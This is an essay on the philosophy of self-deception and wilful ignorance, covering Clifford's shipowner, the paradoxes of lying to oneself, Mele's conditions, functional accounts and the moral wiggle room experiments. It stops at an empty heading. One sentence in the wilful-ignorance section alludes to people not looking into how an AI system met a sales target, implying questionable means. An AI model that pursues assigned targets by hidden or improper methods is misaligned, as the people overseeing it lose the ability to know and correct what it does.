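# Self-deception and whether people can hide knowledge from themselves

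## What self-deception is and why it looks impossible

Self-deception is acquiring or keeping a belief, or at least sincerely professing it, despite strong contrary evidence and because of a motive, usually that the person wants or needs it to be true. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford gave one of the best-known examples in his essay "The Ethics of Belief". According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, Clifford presented the essay to the Metaphysical Society, a debating club, in 1876 and published a different version in 1877.

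Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and poorly built, and it has often needed repairs. People have hinted to the owner that it may not be seaworthy. The hints make him miserable, and an overhaul would be expensive. So he tells himself that the ship has survived plenty of storms, that Providence will hardly abandon the families aboard, and that it is ungenerous to suspect shipbuilders of dishonesty. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe, and he lets it sail without worrying. When it sinks, he collects the insurance.

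Clifford accepted that the shipowner was sincere but still held him guilty of the deaths. The University of Notre Dame's *Can Beliefs Be Unethical?* reproduces the passage, in which Clifford says the owner got his belief by stifling his doubts and "had knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind". But if the owner knew what he was doing to himself, it is hard to see how it worked.

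The puzzle is much older than Clifford. Plato's *Cratylus* says how bad it is to have the deceiver always at home with you, and Hilpinen's *Some Remarks on Self-Deception* mentions a 1614 book on the subject by Daniel Dyke. Hilpinen traces much of the recent philosophical discussion to Jean-Paul Sartre's account of "bad faith" in *Being and Nothingness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes nearly every aspect of self-deception as controversial, including its definition. It offers only a minimal description, in which some motive or emotion leads a person to what seems to be a false belief, despite evidence against it, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth.

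Four terms are central to these disputes. To believe something is to take it to be true, which normally shows in what a person says, plans, feels and risks. Belief need not be certainty. In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Mele (1997) invites readers who think in degrees of confidence to count anything above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as belief. To know something is, roughly, to believe it on good grounds and be right, so nobody can know that a rotten ship is sound, however sure he feels. Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, such as a surveyor's report, dockyard gossip or a record of past voyages. An avowal is a sincere statement of what one believes.

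A person's avowals usually match the rest of their conduct, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, a student who says calmly that she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, hurries off when her teacher tries to speak to her, and leaves unopened an email about her performance in class, which she dreads reading. Ellen clearly avows that she is doing well, but it is much less clear what she believes.

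### The two paradoxes

"Self-deception" sounds like doing to oneself what one could also do to somebody else, and most of the philosophical problems start with that reading. Van Fraassen observes in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire* that every approach to the subject soon leads back to an inconsistency in the name.

In a case of ordinary lying, a shipowner knows that his ship is rotten but tells the emigrants that it is sound, and they believe him. It seems essential to this deception that he believes the truth while he tells them the falsehood, and that he misleads them on purpose. If he had believed his own assurance, he would only have misinformed them. Mele describes both features as assumptions that many writers treat as true by definition. These writers have some reason to want self-deception to fit the same pattern. If the shipowner misled himself on purpose while knowing the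 truth, it is obvious how he differs from a man who was merely wrong, and why Clifford could blame him.

Now let one man play both parts.

1. Whoever deceives someone into believing that the ship is sound must himself believe, correctly, that she is not.
2. The victim of the deception believes that she is sound.
3. In self-deception the deceiver and the victim are the same man.
4. So the shipowner believes that the ship is sound and also believes that she is not.

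This is the static paradox, the puzzle of how one person can believe a claim and its denial at the same time. The argument has a gap, because nothing in the first three steps concerns timing. Mele (2000) gives a counterexample in *Self-Deception Unmasked*. Someone mails a letter containing a lie, then comes to believe the lie himself before the letter arrives. The reader believes it too, so the deception succeeds, but the two never hold opposite beliefs at the same time. The paradox therefore needs the further premise that self-deception resembles the *typical* lie, in which the liar goes on disbelieving what the victim believes.

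That addition makes the result strange, though how strange depends on the wording. People often hold inconsistent beliefs. A man can believe that his ship sails on Tuesday and that it sails on the 14th without noticing that the 14th is a Wednesday. Baghramian and Nicholson point out in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* that believing both a claim and its negation is not a formal contradiction, but both believing and *not* believing a claim is. If self-deception strictly copies lying, it also leads to the formal contradiction. A liar lacks the belief that his victim has, so a man who lies to himself would both have that belief and lack it.

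Even the milder version is harder to make sense of than the muddle over sailing dates. The man who mixed up the dates has never compared his two beliefs. The shipowner's beliefs directly contradict each other, and on the lying model one helps cause the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* notes that defenders of the model generally think a person produces the false belief because they recognize the truth. On this view, the owner sets out to believe his ship is safe because he sees that it is unsafe.

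The dynamic paradox concerns the process of deceiving oneself, which seems unable to work when one knows the plan. If deceiving is always intentional, and if people know what they are intentionally doing, then the shipowner knows that he is trying to make himself believe something false. But such tricks work only on people who are unaware of them. No emigrant would board if the owner admitted that his assurances were meant to fool everyone. When the owner tries to fool himself, he always knows his own intention. If he dwelt on the ship's past voyages, he would notice that he had chosen them to reassure himself, and they would no longer reassure him.

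Many philosophers deny that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves, but then something else has to explain why the process serves its purpose so well. Deceivers ordinarily succeed by following a strategy, and the shipowner thought about the old voyages and the honest builders and avoided thinking about the hull, much as if he were following one. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, raises the same difficulty with a businesswoman who maintains that her failing company is recovering. If she doesn't believe at any level that the business is about to fail, how does she know to avoid her accountant?

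Attempts to escape the paradoxes include dividing the mind, spreading the process over time and abandoning the comparison with lying.

### What self-deception is not

Small changes to Clifford's story turn the owner into something other than a self-deceiver.

The lying owner is the easiest case to distinguish from self-deception, because he has no false belief about his ship. He might admit the truth to his wife in private.

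If the shipowner had hired a competent surveyor who missed the rot and certified the hull, his belief that the ship was sound would be an honest error, false but consistent with the evidence he had. A reply to Clifford in The Spectator in January 1877 gave a different example of an innocent believer, a friend of the shipowner who trusts him completely, means to sail in the ship himself, and dismisses any question about it as incredible. The writer called this a "generous mistake" and said the owner's fault lay in his self-interest. The writer added that self-interest can also taint disbelief, as when a man with his whole fortune in an enterprise refuses to believe a report that it is a fraud.

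The point about motive is good, but the surveyor's client is a clearer example of it than the friend, who is a doubtful one because affection is also a motive. If the friend received strong evidence against the ship and dismissed it because he could not bear to think badly of his friend, he would look rather like a self-deceiver.

Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone by mistake counts as deceiving them. Mele once told his son, wrongly, that the son's keys were on a desk. He says that in one dictionary sense he deceived his son, because he caused him to believe something false. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, replies that Mele only misled his son by mistake, like someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because they think it is. Krstić argues that mistakes are failures, while a deceiver succeeds at something. Mele's weak sense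 of the word does exist, since "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car" is good English, but that doesn't show that people mean it in this sense when they tell a friend to stop deceiving himself.

Wishful thinking is harder to separate from self-deception. A man who has just inherited a ship and heard nothing about her condition might feel sure that she will make the crossing because he wants her to. He is thinking wishfully because he believes without evidence, whereas Clifford's owner believes against the evidence he has heard. Van Leeuwen draws the line here, as do Baghramian and Nicholson. Others think that a self-deceiver must recognise that the evidence is contrary, while Mele thinks a self-deceiver need only have more of it than a wishful thinker does. Philosophers who regard self-deception as deliberate say that intention is the whole difference, since nobody sets out to think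 wishfully. The distinction is still in dispute, as the University of Notre Dame page classes Clifford's own shipowner as a wishful thinker, and Lynch (2026) devotes an article to the question, *From Wishful Thinking to Self-Deception*.

In wilful ignorance, a person avoids information that he suspects would be unwelcome. The wilfully ignorant shipowner feels vaguely uneasy about the hull and cancels the survey. On Van Leeuwen's account he is not self-deceived, because he does not yet have the evidence that his belief is false. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, instead asks whether the person is mistaken about himself. Someone who cheerfully admits to ignoring certain facts because they would spoil a belief he treasures is not mistaken about himself, so he is wilfully ignorant even if he already has those facts. A self-deceiver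 would deny ignoring anything. By that test, Clifford's owner is self-deceived only if he would sincerely say that he had considered the matter fairly.

Van Leeuwen observes that self-deceivers, unlike people with bizarre delusions, have some evidence for their beliefs. A deluded shipowner might believe that angels replace the planks every night. Clifford's shipowner relies on the ship's past voyages, which are evidence that it is safe, but much weaker evidence than he takes them to be.

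Self-deceived people usually believe what they would like to be true, but some believe what they wish were false. A shipowner terrified of losing his ship might become convinced, on flimsy grounds, that a sound hull is rotten. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception, and their stock example is the jealous husband who decides that his faithful wife is having an affair. Such cases are the reason to define self-deception by motives in general, rather than by a wish that the belief be true.

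### The case that there is no such thing

A few philosophers accept the lying model and agree that it leads to paradox, so they conclude that nobody has ever deceived himself. Their basic argument is that if the shipowner knows what he is doing, he is not deceived and must be pretending, and if he does not know, he has only made a mistake, which is not enough to count as deception.

Sceptics explain apparent self-deception in different ways. Baghramian and Nicholson report that Mary Haight suggests supposed self-deceivers are really deceiving other people, which would make Clifford's shipowner a liar. David Kipp contends that no motive or strategy could keep a supposed self-deceiver from realising that his belief is false. Steffan Borge argues that every theory of self-deception avoids paradox by giving up either the "self" or the "deception". In his view, what people call self-deception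 is a failure to understand their own emotions and how those emotions affect their lives.

Most philosophers are unpersuaded. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, the field has tended for decades to assume that self-deception is real. One reason is that self-deception looks like the most obvious explanation in so many cases. Haight's proposal fits some of them, but it is hard to apply to people who keep professing the belief when there is nobody to impress and ruin themselves by acting on it. Van Leeuwen's businesswoman, for example, takes out a loan counting on profits that are not coming.

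The other reason is that a mistaken definition of something does not prove that the thing doesn't exist. Mele compares self-deception with addiction. Suppose that people ordinarily think of addictions as diseases, and researchers then show they are not. People would conclude that they had misunderstood addiction, not that there are no addicts. "Self-deception", likewise, is a name for whatever explains a familiar kind of behaviour. If that turns out to involve no contradictory beliefs and no deliberate plan, the lying model is wrong.

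The lying model may not reflect what ordinary speakers mean by self-deception. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024), in *Self-Deception*, ran experiments on the everyday concept and concluded that it probably works as a prototype, with better and worse examples but no strict definition. Participants treated any one of an intention, a change of belief or a motive as enough for self-deception, but none of them as necessary. This undermines the sceptics' claim to speak for common sense, since both paradoxes depend on strict requirements, but it cannot show what goes on in a self-deceiver's mind.

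Surveys in which people overrate themselves are weaker evidence for self-deception than they look. Mele opens his book with surveys in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and 25% of a million high-school seniors put themselves in the top 1% for getting on with others. At least 24 in every 25 of those students must be wrong. But a general tendency to think well of oneself can produce such figures even if no one has faced and resisted contrary evidence, and Van Leeuwen classes this tendency separately, as self-inflation bias. The surveys make it very likely that wishes affect beliefs, but they do not show that any particular person is self-deceived.

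Borge's complaint has held up better than the claim that self-deception is impossible. Krstić, who believes that self-deception exists, argues that the main theories still fail to show how a self deceives itself.

### Three questions about what the person knows

People can argue over the definition of self-deception for a long time without asking how much of the truth a particular person knows. Three questions address that more directly.

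A self-deceiver may never have believed the truth. Clifford's shipowner had doubts about his ship, which is less than believing it unsafe. If he talked himself out of those doubts before they became a belief, he never held the belief that the static paradox requires, and Mele thinks that ordinary self-deceivers need never have held it. An owner who had put his thumb through the planking would have believed the ship unsafe before he deceived himself.

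The truth may still guide what self-deceived people do. The Stanford entry discusses Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist invented by the philosopher Amélie Rorty. She maintains that she does not have cancer, but she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that hint at a departure. On one reading, she has retained knowledge, because the unwelcome truth she denies still steers part of her behaviour. Mele replies that she need only think there is a significant chance that she is ill to behave this way. The same dispute would arise if the shipowner quietly kept his nephew off the passenger list.

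One test of whether self-deceivers know the truth is whether they would state it if being right mattered more to them. Lynch argues that willingness to take risks on an assumption is a mark of real belief. Clifford's story is a poor test by that standard, because the shipowner had insured his ship and stayed ashore. If he had to send his own children on the ship and suddenly remembered the poor state of the hull, he might be admitting what he had known all along, or he might be looking at the evidence properly for the first time. His change of answer alone wouldn't show which. If he put the children on board, he believed the ship was safe, regardless of what he ought to have known.

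## Whether people mislead themselves by intention, by bias or by function

Intentionalists think that typical self-deceivers mislead themselves on purpose. They take Clifford literally when he says that the shipowner worked himself into his belief "knowingly and willingly". They therefore have to answer the dynamic paradox, and most do so by separating the deceiver from the deceived, either in time or as different parts of one mind.

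### Fooling a later self

A person can fairly easily deceive himself on purpose if he later forgets doing it. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who forges entries in his friends' diaries. One day Ike writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing that this is false and counting on forgetting that he made it up. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it.

The philosophers Roy Sorensen and José Luis Bermúdez argue that self-deception can be a drawn-out process of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more serious example, in which an official destroys the records of her own illegal acts and fakes diary entries and emails to cover them up. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten the tampering, and the faked evidence persuades her that she is innocent. She never believes that she is guilty and that she is innocent at the same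 time. A person can even deceive themselves this way without forgetting the plan. An atheist who decides that belief in God is the best bet might practise a religion until he believes in it, still remember how he started, and thank God for using such a poor motive to bring him to faith.

If the shipowner had done something like this, he would have known that the ship was rotten when he started and no longer known it when she sailed. But Clifford's shipowner doesn't doctor any records. He talks himself out of his doubts while he still remembers the reasons for them, and most everyday cases look more like his than like Ike's. Krstić makes this objection using the example of a friend who insists that he is great at his job, although everyone has watched him fail at it. The friend is already deceiving himself, without having to forget anything first. The philosopher Robert Audi, in a reply to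 Mele, doubts that Ike's trick counts as self-deception. He calls it "self-caused deception", since someone who plays such a trick can end up like anyone else who has a false belief and good evidence for it. That seems right. The diary cases prove that people can deceive themselves intentionally, but they explain very little of what people usually mean by self-deception.

### Dividing the mind

The other kind of separation allows the planner and the victim to exist at the same time. Donald Davidson was among those who think that recognising the truth motivates the false belief. That recognition has to persist while it motivates the belief, so something must keep the two apart. Davidson proposed only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes. David Pears proposed a separate centre of agency, and Amélie Rorty went furthest, proposing a fairly independent sub-agent with its own beliefs, desires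 and intentions. On any of these views, some part of the shipowner still recognised the truth as he watched the ship leave.

Sigmund Freud described a censor in the mind that keeps unwelcome wishes and memories out of consciousness. Sartre objected in *Being and Nothingness* that the censor must be aware of the thoughts it blocks, because it has to tell them apart from the harmless ones it lets through. It must also be aware that it is blocking them. Yet its purpose is to keep the person unaware of them. Sartre concluded that the censor would itself be in bad faith, and that Freud had therefore only moved the problem from the whole person to one part of the mind.

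A defender of divided minds could reply that the censor knows the truth and hides it from the rest of the person. That removes the contradiction, but it turns self-deception into one agent lying to another, and Krstić objects that the self then no longer deceives itself. The defender could also reply that sorting does not require knowledge. A smoke alarm reacts to smoke and mostly ignores steam without knowing anything about fires. If the censor works like that, Sartre's argument fails, but so does the claim that anyone intended the deception. Sartre's argument is less of a threat to Davidson's boundary because the boundary isn't an agent, but Davidson then needs to explain why it falls in such a convenient place.

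It is also unclear whether anyone has such parts. People say that "part of" a man knows his wife has left for good. John Barnden, a computer scientist who studies metaphor, argues in another reply to Mele that such talk is a useful figure of speech, not evidence of real sub-persons. Some psychologists have reported that people pursue goals flexibly without being conscious of them, which might make an unconscious plan to deceive oneself seem less strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this research controversial, and philosophers dispute whether it applies to self-deception.

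William Talbott thinks that self-deception is intentional but does not require a divided mind, because people can act intentionally without knowing their own intentions. If the shipowner would rather believe that the ship is sound than not believe it, *whether or not it is true*, that preference gives him a reason to bias his own thinking, and Talbott expects him to try. On this account, the owner never has to believe that the ship is rotten. As evidence of strategy, Talbott points to how ingeniously self-deceivers resist the suggestion that they believe something because it suits them. This is a good observation, but someone who merely dislikes the suggestion would presumably resist it too.

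### Mele's six conditions

On the deflationary account, a motive biases how people handle evidence, and they deceive themselves without intending to. For example, Sid wants his classmate Roz to love him, so when she turns him down and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died, lingers over photographs of the two of them together and turns away from memories of him going off to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, wrongly, that she was his favourite, and neither she nor Sid starts out believing the truth.

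Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, gives six conditions. A person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if:

1. the belief is false;
2. the person treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to, in a way biased by a motive;
3. this biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a "nondeviant" way, which excludes flukes;
4. the evidence the person has at the time supports the opposite belief better;
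5. the person consciously believes at the time that there is a significant chance that the opposite is true;
6. the belief comes from "reflective, critical reasoning", and the person is wrong to think that this reasoning was properly directed.

The first four conditions date from the 1990s, and Mele added the other two in answer to critics. On this view, anyone who meets all six is self-deceived, but people can be self-deceived without meeting them all. In one example, Betty works for a politician and hopes that he isn't sexist, so she looks through his voting record and asks her colleagues in the campaign office about him. She could miss the obvious evidence against him so completely that the evidence she has favours him. She would then fail the fourth condition, but Mele still counts her as self-deceived.

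Self-deceivers still act intentionally. Beth, for example, chooses which photographs to look at. But a man who intentionally flips a switch and so starts an electrical fire has not intentionally started the fire. Mele argues that people can likewise deceive themselves unintentionally by intentionally dwelling on pleasant evidence. Martin (1997), in *Self-deceiving intentions*, objects that many ordinary cases centre on intentions to avoid painful topics and escape unpleasant truths. Mele's distinction weakens this objection, since someone can intend to avoid a topic without intending to acquire a false belief about it. Clifford's shipowner can be read in the same way. He knowingly and willingly thought about past voyages and the honesty of shipbuilders, but it doesn't follow that he knew he was misleading himself, or that he ever knew the ship was unsafe.

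### What it costs to be wrong

People often want something to be true without coming to believe it. A mother who desperately wants her child to be well may be the first to notice a symptom. If desire biases belief, we need to explain why it does so only some of the time. Bermúdez calls this the selectivity problem, and he thinks only an intention to acquire the belief can explain the difference.

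Mele answers with a theory of everyday reasoning from the psychologists Friedrich, Trope and Liberman. They propose that people testing a claim try mainly to avoid whichever mistake would be worse for them. Each person has one threshold of confidence for accepting the claim and another for rejecting it, and stops investigating once they reach either one. The more a person dreads believing the claim falsely, the higher the threshold for accepting it. The effort of gathering more information also affects the thresholds.

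A simplified calculation, which ignores the effort of investigating, shows how far a threshold could move when one error feels worse than the other. Suppose the shipowner feels that wrongly rejecting the claim that his ship is sound would be four times as bad as wrongly accepting it. Wrongly rejecting it would mean a needless overhaul, whereas he has insured the ship and won't be on board. Let *q* be the probability that the ship is sound.

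- If he accepts the claim, he is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so his expected cost is 1 × (1 − *q*).
- If he rejects it, he is wrong with probability *q*, so his expected cost is 4 × *q*.

The two expected losses are equal when 1 − *q* = 4*q*, which gives *q* = 0.2. Above that, accepting has the lower expected loss. In general, the threshold is the loss from wrongly accepting divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors, so an emigrant for whom wrongly accepting is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting would want a probability of at least 0.8. If the evidence put the probability that the ship was sound at 0.5, the owner would accept that it was and the emigrant would not board.

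The low threshold does not by itself explain self-deception. A shipowner who thinks his ship is only 20% likely to be sound might well send her out, but he would be reckless rather than self-deceived, because by Mele's own rule of thumb belief requires a confidence above 0.5. The theory also needs its claim that a strong aversion to one mistake affects what people look for, how they read neutral evidence and when they stop looking. An owner who dreads the overhaul asks himself what reasons there are to think the ship sound, finds several, and is soon quite confident. Mele argues that the aversion can do this without the owner thinking that such a search will spare him the mistake he dreads more. This effect on how people handle evidence probably matters more for self-deception than the low threshold does.

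People want to avoid some errors more than others, and this gives a decent answer to the selectivity problem of why a desire biases belief on some occasions but not others. Mele discusses Don, an academic who persuades himself that a journal was wrong to reject his article. A few weeks earlier, Don had wanted just as much to believe that the article was ready to submit, and had about equally good evidence, yet he revised the article for another week. He may have strongly wanted to avoid submitting an unfinished paper, but cared much less about misjudging a rejection that had already happened. Mele adds that if Don formed an intention to deceive himself on only one of these occasions, something must have differed to produce the intention, and that difference might have produced the bias directly.

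Marko Jurjako raises a similar objection to intentionalism, and *Self-deception and Selectivity* (Bermúdez, 2017) is a reply to him. Jurjako argues that an intention to believe must arise either by chance, which explains nothing, or by conscious decision, which does not sound like ordinary self-deception. Bermúdez suggests a third source, the way people frame their situation. A husband might see believing in his wife as an act of loyalty, and because he wants to be loyal, he intentionally comes to believe that she is faithful. This is psychologically plausible, but if seeing belief as loyalty is enough to produce the intention, it could just as well make him interpret her late evenings charitably without any intention. The selectivity problem therefore seems to affect every theory of self-deception, which makes it a poor reason to prefer intentionalism. Nobody can yet predict from a person's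 desires and evidence alone when self-deception will happen.

### Believing what one fears

"Twisted" self-deception, like that of the jealous husband, is hard for intentionalists to explain, because they usually suppose that the intention serves a desire to hold the belief. Pears suggested that the husband has an ulterior motive, since his suspicion keeps him vigilant against rivals. Annette Barnes suggested that the motive is to reduce anxiety. Someone terrified of a house fire may decide that she has left the stove on, so she goes back to check and then feels better.

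The error-cost theory explains the husband's belief without further assumptions. If trusting an unfaithful wife seems nine times as bad to him as suspecting a faithful one, then by the same calculation he will believe she is having an affair once the probability reaches 0.1. Mele cites psychologists who interpret jealousy as a mechanism for protecting close relationships. On that view, misplaced trust would be the worse mistake, because it leaves the husband doing nothing about a rival.

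This explanation is weak because one can easily make it fit almost any belief after the event by assuming that the opposite error would have been worse. Krstić mentions parents who convince themselves that they are to blame for their child's death from leukaemia, a belief that seems only to harm them. Perhaps they would find it even worse to be helpless, which would make wrongly denying their guilt the worse error. The theory would be much more convincing if somebody first measured how bad people would find each error and then predicted their beliefs from that. Mele endorses only a qualified version of the theory.

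### Doubts, and mistakes about oneself

Several critics object that people can meet the original four conditions while being too comfortable with their belief to count as self-deceived. In a reply to Mele, the philosopher Kent Bach considers a betrayed husband who has weighed the evidence badly, concluded that his wife is faithful and never thought about it again. Bach denies that this husband is self-deceived, because a self-deceiver has to keep pushing the thought away when the truth is "dangerously close at hand". Audi similarly thinks that a self-deceiver sincerely avows one thing while knowing, or at least correctly believing, another.

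Mele replies, as in the case of Dr Androvna, that suspicion is enough. A husband who is 70% sure that his wife is faithful believes that she is, but his remaining doubt is enough to make him ask where she has been. Suspicion would also explain how the businesswoman with the failing company knows to avoid her accountant, since people avoid bad news that they merely think likely. The fifth condition makes this suspicion part of the account. Mele still thinks that self-deception can occur without strain, and that an author who calmly misreads a justified rejection has deceived himself.

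Suspicion explains the milder cases well, including that of Clifford's shipowner. He has conscious doubts while he is persuading himself that the ship is seaworthy, which is when the fifth condition applies, but none by the time it sails. Suspicion explains less well the case of someone whose every private arrangement assumes the worst. Some philosophers instead deny that such people hold the welcome belief at all.

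The other complaint is that self-deceivers must be wrong about themselves as well as about the world. This was the point of Holton's test, under which someone who freely admits to ignoring the evidence is not self-deceived. Dion Scott-Kakures makes a related argument using the example of a hungry cat that hears a noise, takes it for food going into her bowl, and runs to the kitchen. A desire has biased the cat's belief, if cats have beliefs, but nobody would call her self-deceived. He thinks this is because she doesn't reason reflectively, and so doesn't mistakenly believe that reason is directing her inquiry.

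Mele has no objection to adding this, and it became the sixth condition. The shipowner meets it if he thought he was considering the matter fairly. Jordi Fernández worries that it excludes people who never reflect on their reasons, but the conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so people who don't meet them may still be deceiving themselves. With the two additions, the full list establishes self-deception in fewer cases. It no longer settles the cases of the calm author and the bigot who has never doubted his opinions, which were the ones Mele and the critics disagreed about.

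### Behaviour whose function is to mislead

Krstić raises the same objection to Sid's case as to the story of the son's keys, that a mistake is not a deception. Krstić wants a definition that excludes mistakes but does not require an intention, and takes it from biology. A western hognose snake that cannot scare off a predator rolls over, goes limp and lets its tongue hang out. Playing dead is deceptive because its function is to mislead, whether or not the snake intends to.

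A thing's function, in the sense used here, is whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for. Krstić distinguishes the function from its further result. The heart's function is to beat, and blood circulates as a result. The function of playing dead is to mislead predators, and the result is that they leave.

People can do something for its result without knowing that its function is to deceive. Some women in Renaissance Venice used extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils and look more beautiful. Pupils also widen when people look at someone they are sexually attracted to, and Krstić argues that wide pupils look beautiful because they give a false impression of attraction. The women knew only that the extract made them look more beautiful, so they deceived people without intending to.

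Self-deception follows the same pattern. A person does something because of a desire, an emotion or an interest, or as part of an unconscious strategy. The function of doing it in that context is to mislead, and the person is misled as a result. The friend who is bad at his job blames his boss for his failures and feels less anxious. He may notice that blaming the boss makes him feel better without realising that it does so by misleading him. Krstić accepts that some self-deceivers intend to mislead themselves, and that some suspect they are doing it.

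The proposal improves on the deflationary account by explaining why "deception" is the right word without bringing back either paradox, but it is doubtful that it explains more about people. Krstić and Mele agree that Sid is self-deceived and that his desire led him to misread Roz. They disagree about whether his excuses have the function of misleading him, and Krstić treats it as fairly uncontroversial that they do. The function is much less clear in other cases. A man who ignores the signs that his wife married him for money might be misleading himself, or he might be turning away from something unpleasant, as people do from a wound. Krstić concedes that the account does not yet show how to tell which, but regards defining self-deception and recognising it as separate tasks.

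That is a fair division of labour, but it replaces the question of how a man could intend to fool himself with the question of how his habit of making excuses came to have the function of fooling him. Relief from anxiety might have reinforced the habit, but blaming the boss also brings relief when the boss really is at fault. Krstić says that the same behaviour can have different functions in different contexts, but a vervet monkey that gives a false leopard alarm to keep a rival away can presumably tell that there is no leopard. If the friend's excuses have one function when they are true and another when they are false, it would help to know whether anything in him detects the difference. If something does, we again have to ask what he knows.

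On the functional account, Clifford's shipowner could have deceived himself whether he knew the truth, suspected it or had no idea. He deceived himself if his thoughts about Providence and honest shipbuilders had the function of misleading him and did mislead him. To find that out, we would need some history of how he came to think that way when money was at stake, and Clifford tells us only about the one ship.

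## Choosing not to find out

A shipowner who cancels the survey of his ship has fewer doubts to talk himself out of than Clifford's shipowner had. Wilful ignorance of this kind starts with a suspicion, an easy way to check it and a reason to prefer not knowing. People often claim afterwards that they did not know, which may well be true. They avoid knowledge in this way about atrocities, as Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer later said he had done, and about smaller matters, such as how an AI system met the sales target they gave it.

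The check has to be cheap, because if a survey costs a month's profit, it is hard to tell whether an owner who skips it is avoiding bad news or saving money. The cost also affects how much he is to blame. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, argues that people are obliged to find things out when doing so is easy and would help a well-meaning person act better. Because the obligation comes from the good the knowledge would do, an owner who cancels a cheap survey has done something wrong even if he never forms a false belief about his ship.

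### How much a person has to suspect

Mele's point that suspicion is enough to make people avoid bad news applies even better to wilful ignorance than to self-deception. Ellen, the biology student, could leave her teacher's email unopened even if she had no definite idea of her marks.

The more precisely someone avoids a truth, the more they must already know about it. A man who leaves all his post unopened may know nothing about what it contains. If he opens everything except letters from his bank, he probably suspects that his finances are in trouble. If he opens the bank's harmless letters and leaves only the ones about his debts, he must have some idea of what is in each envelope. For the same reason, someone who asks dozens of questions but never the important one gives more grounds for suspicion than someone who asks nothing.

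Strong suspicion makes ignorance less useful. A shipowner who is 99% sure that his ship's hull is rotten has hardly anything left to find out, and he can't easily tell himself that he would have acted if he had known. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of the experiments, reports that ignorance is less morally troubling when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone. People probably find it easiest to avoid a question when they have some reason to worry about the answer but can still expect it to be harmless.

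### The moral wiggle room experiment

Outside the laboratory, nobody can measure exactly what a person suspected. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, avoided this problem by telling participants the odds. Each participant chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous stranger. In the baseline version, option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid both $5. Most participants (74%) gave up the extra dollar and chose B.

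In the other version, choosers could see their own payments but not the stranger's. They knew that one of two equally likely sets of payments applied, and that they could click a button to find out which, for free.

| | If interests conflict | If interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | chooser $6, stranger $1 | chooser $6, stranger $5 |
| Option B | chooser $5, stranger $5 | chooser $5, stranger $1 |

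Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of them took option A. Among the people who clicked and found that interests conflicted, only 25% took it. Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2025) report in *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* that where interests conflicted, 63% of all choosers ended up with the selfish option, compared with 26% in the baseline.

On average, taking A without looking earns the chooser 50 cents more than looking and acting generously, and it leaves the stranger with $2 less. Someone who looks and then acts generously takes B if interests conflict and A if they agree, so the stranger always gets $5 and the chooser averages $5.50. Someone who takes A without looking always gets $6, but the stranger gets $1 or $5, which averages $3.

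Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many participants had been fair in the baseline mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. If the baseline choices had reflected only how much people cared about a stranger's earnings, the same people would have clicked to reveal those earnings. The researchers called the opportunity to be selfish without appearing so "moral wiggle room".

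The people who didn't click knew there was a 50% chance of leaving the stranger with $1, so they were not deceived about the payments. If they deceived themselves, it was about what sort of people they were. *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models ignorance as a way of preserving the idea that one would have behaved well if informed. Spiekermann mentions a more charitable reading, on which some participants think that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. Those participants need not have deceived themselves about anything, although the principle is suspiciously convenient, since they could have become certain by clicking.

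The original experiment involved only a few dozen choosers, but Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind version. Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, then combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided the information. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points when people could avoid it. Two of the researchers report in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that 55% chose altruistically when they had the information from the start, and 39% did so when they had to ask for it.

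Later studies have mostly found the same thing. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,698 American Democrats and Republicans just before the 2022 midterm elections. When people didn't know their partner's party, selfish choices rose from 28% to 49% once the consequences were hidden. Those who knew the partner's party treated their own side much better when they were shown the consequences, but about two-thirds of participants declined to look whichever side the partner was on. Loyalty seems to have made people reluctant to hurt an ally knowingly, but not much more likely to check whether they were doing so. In Yamamoto and Hashimoto's experiment with 200 Japanese adults, about 60% did not look, even when they had learned that their partner had just lost most of an earlier payment. Vu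 and Molho (2025), in *Reluctant altruism*, describe a study of 7,978 people in 20 countries in which hiding the information reduced altruistic choices by an average of 20 percentage points.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Grossman and Hua found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and they list several experiments that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants. The 40% figure is a fair average for this game, but it doesn't show how many people avoid unwelcome facts in general.

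### Excuses, indifference and inattention

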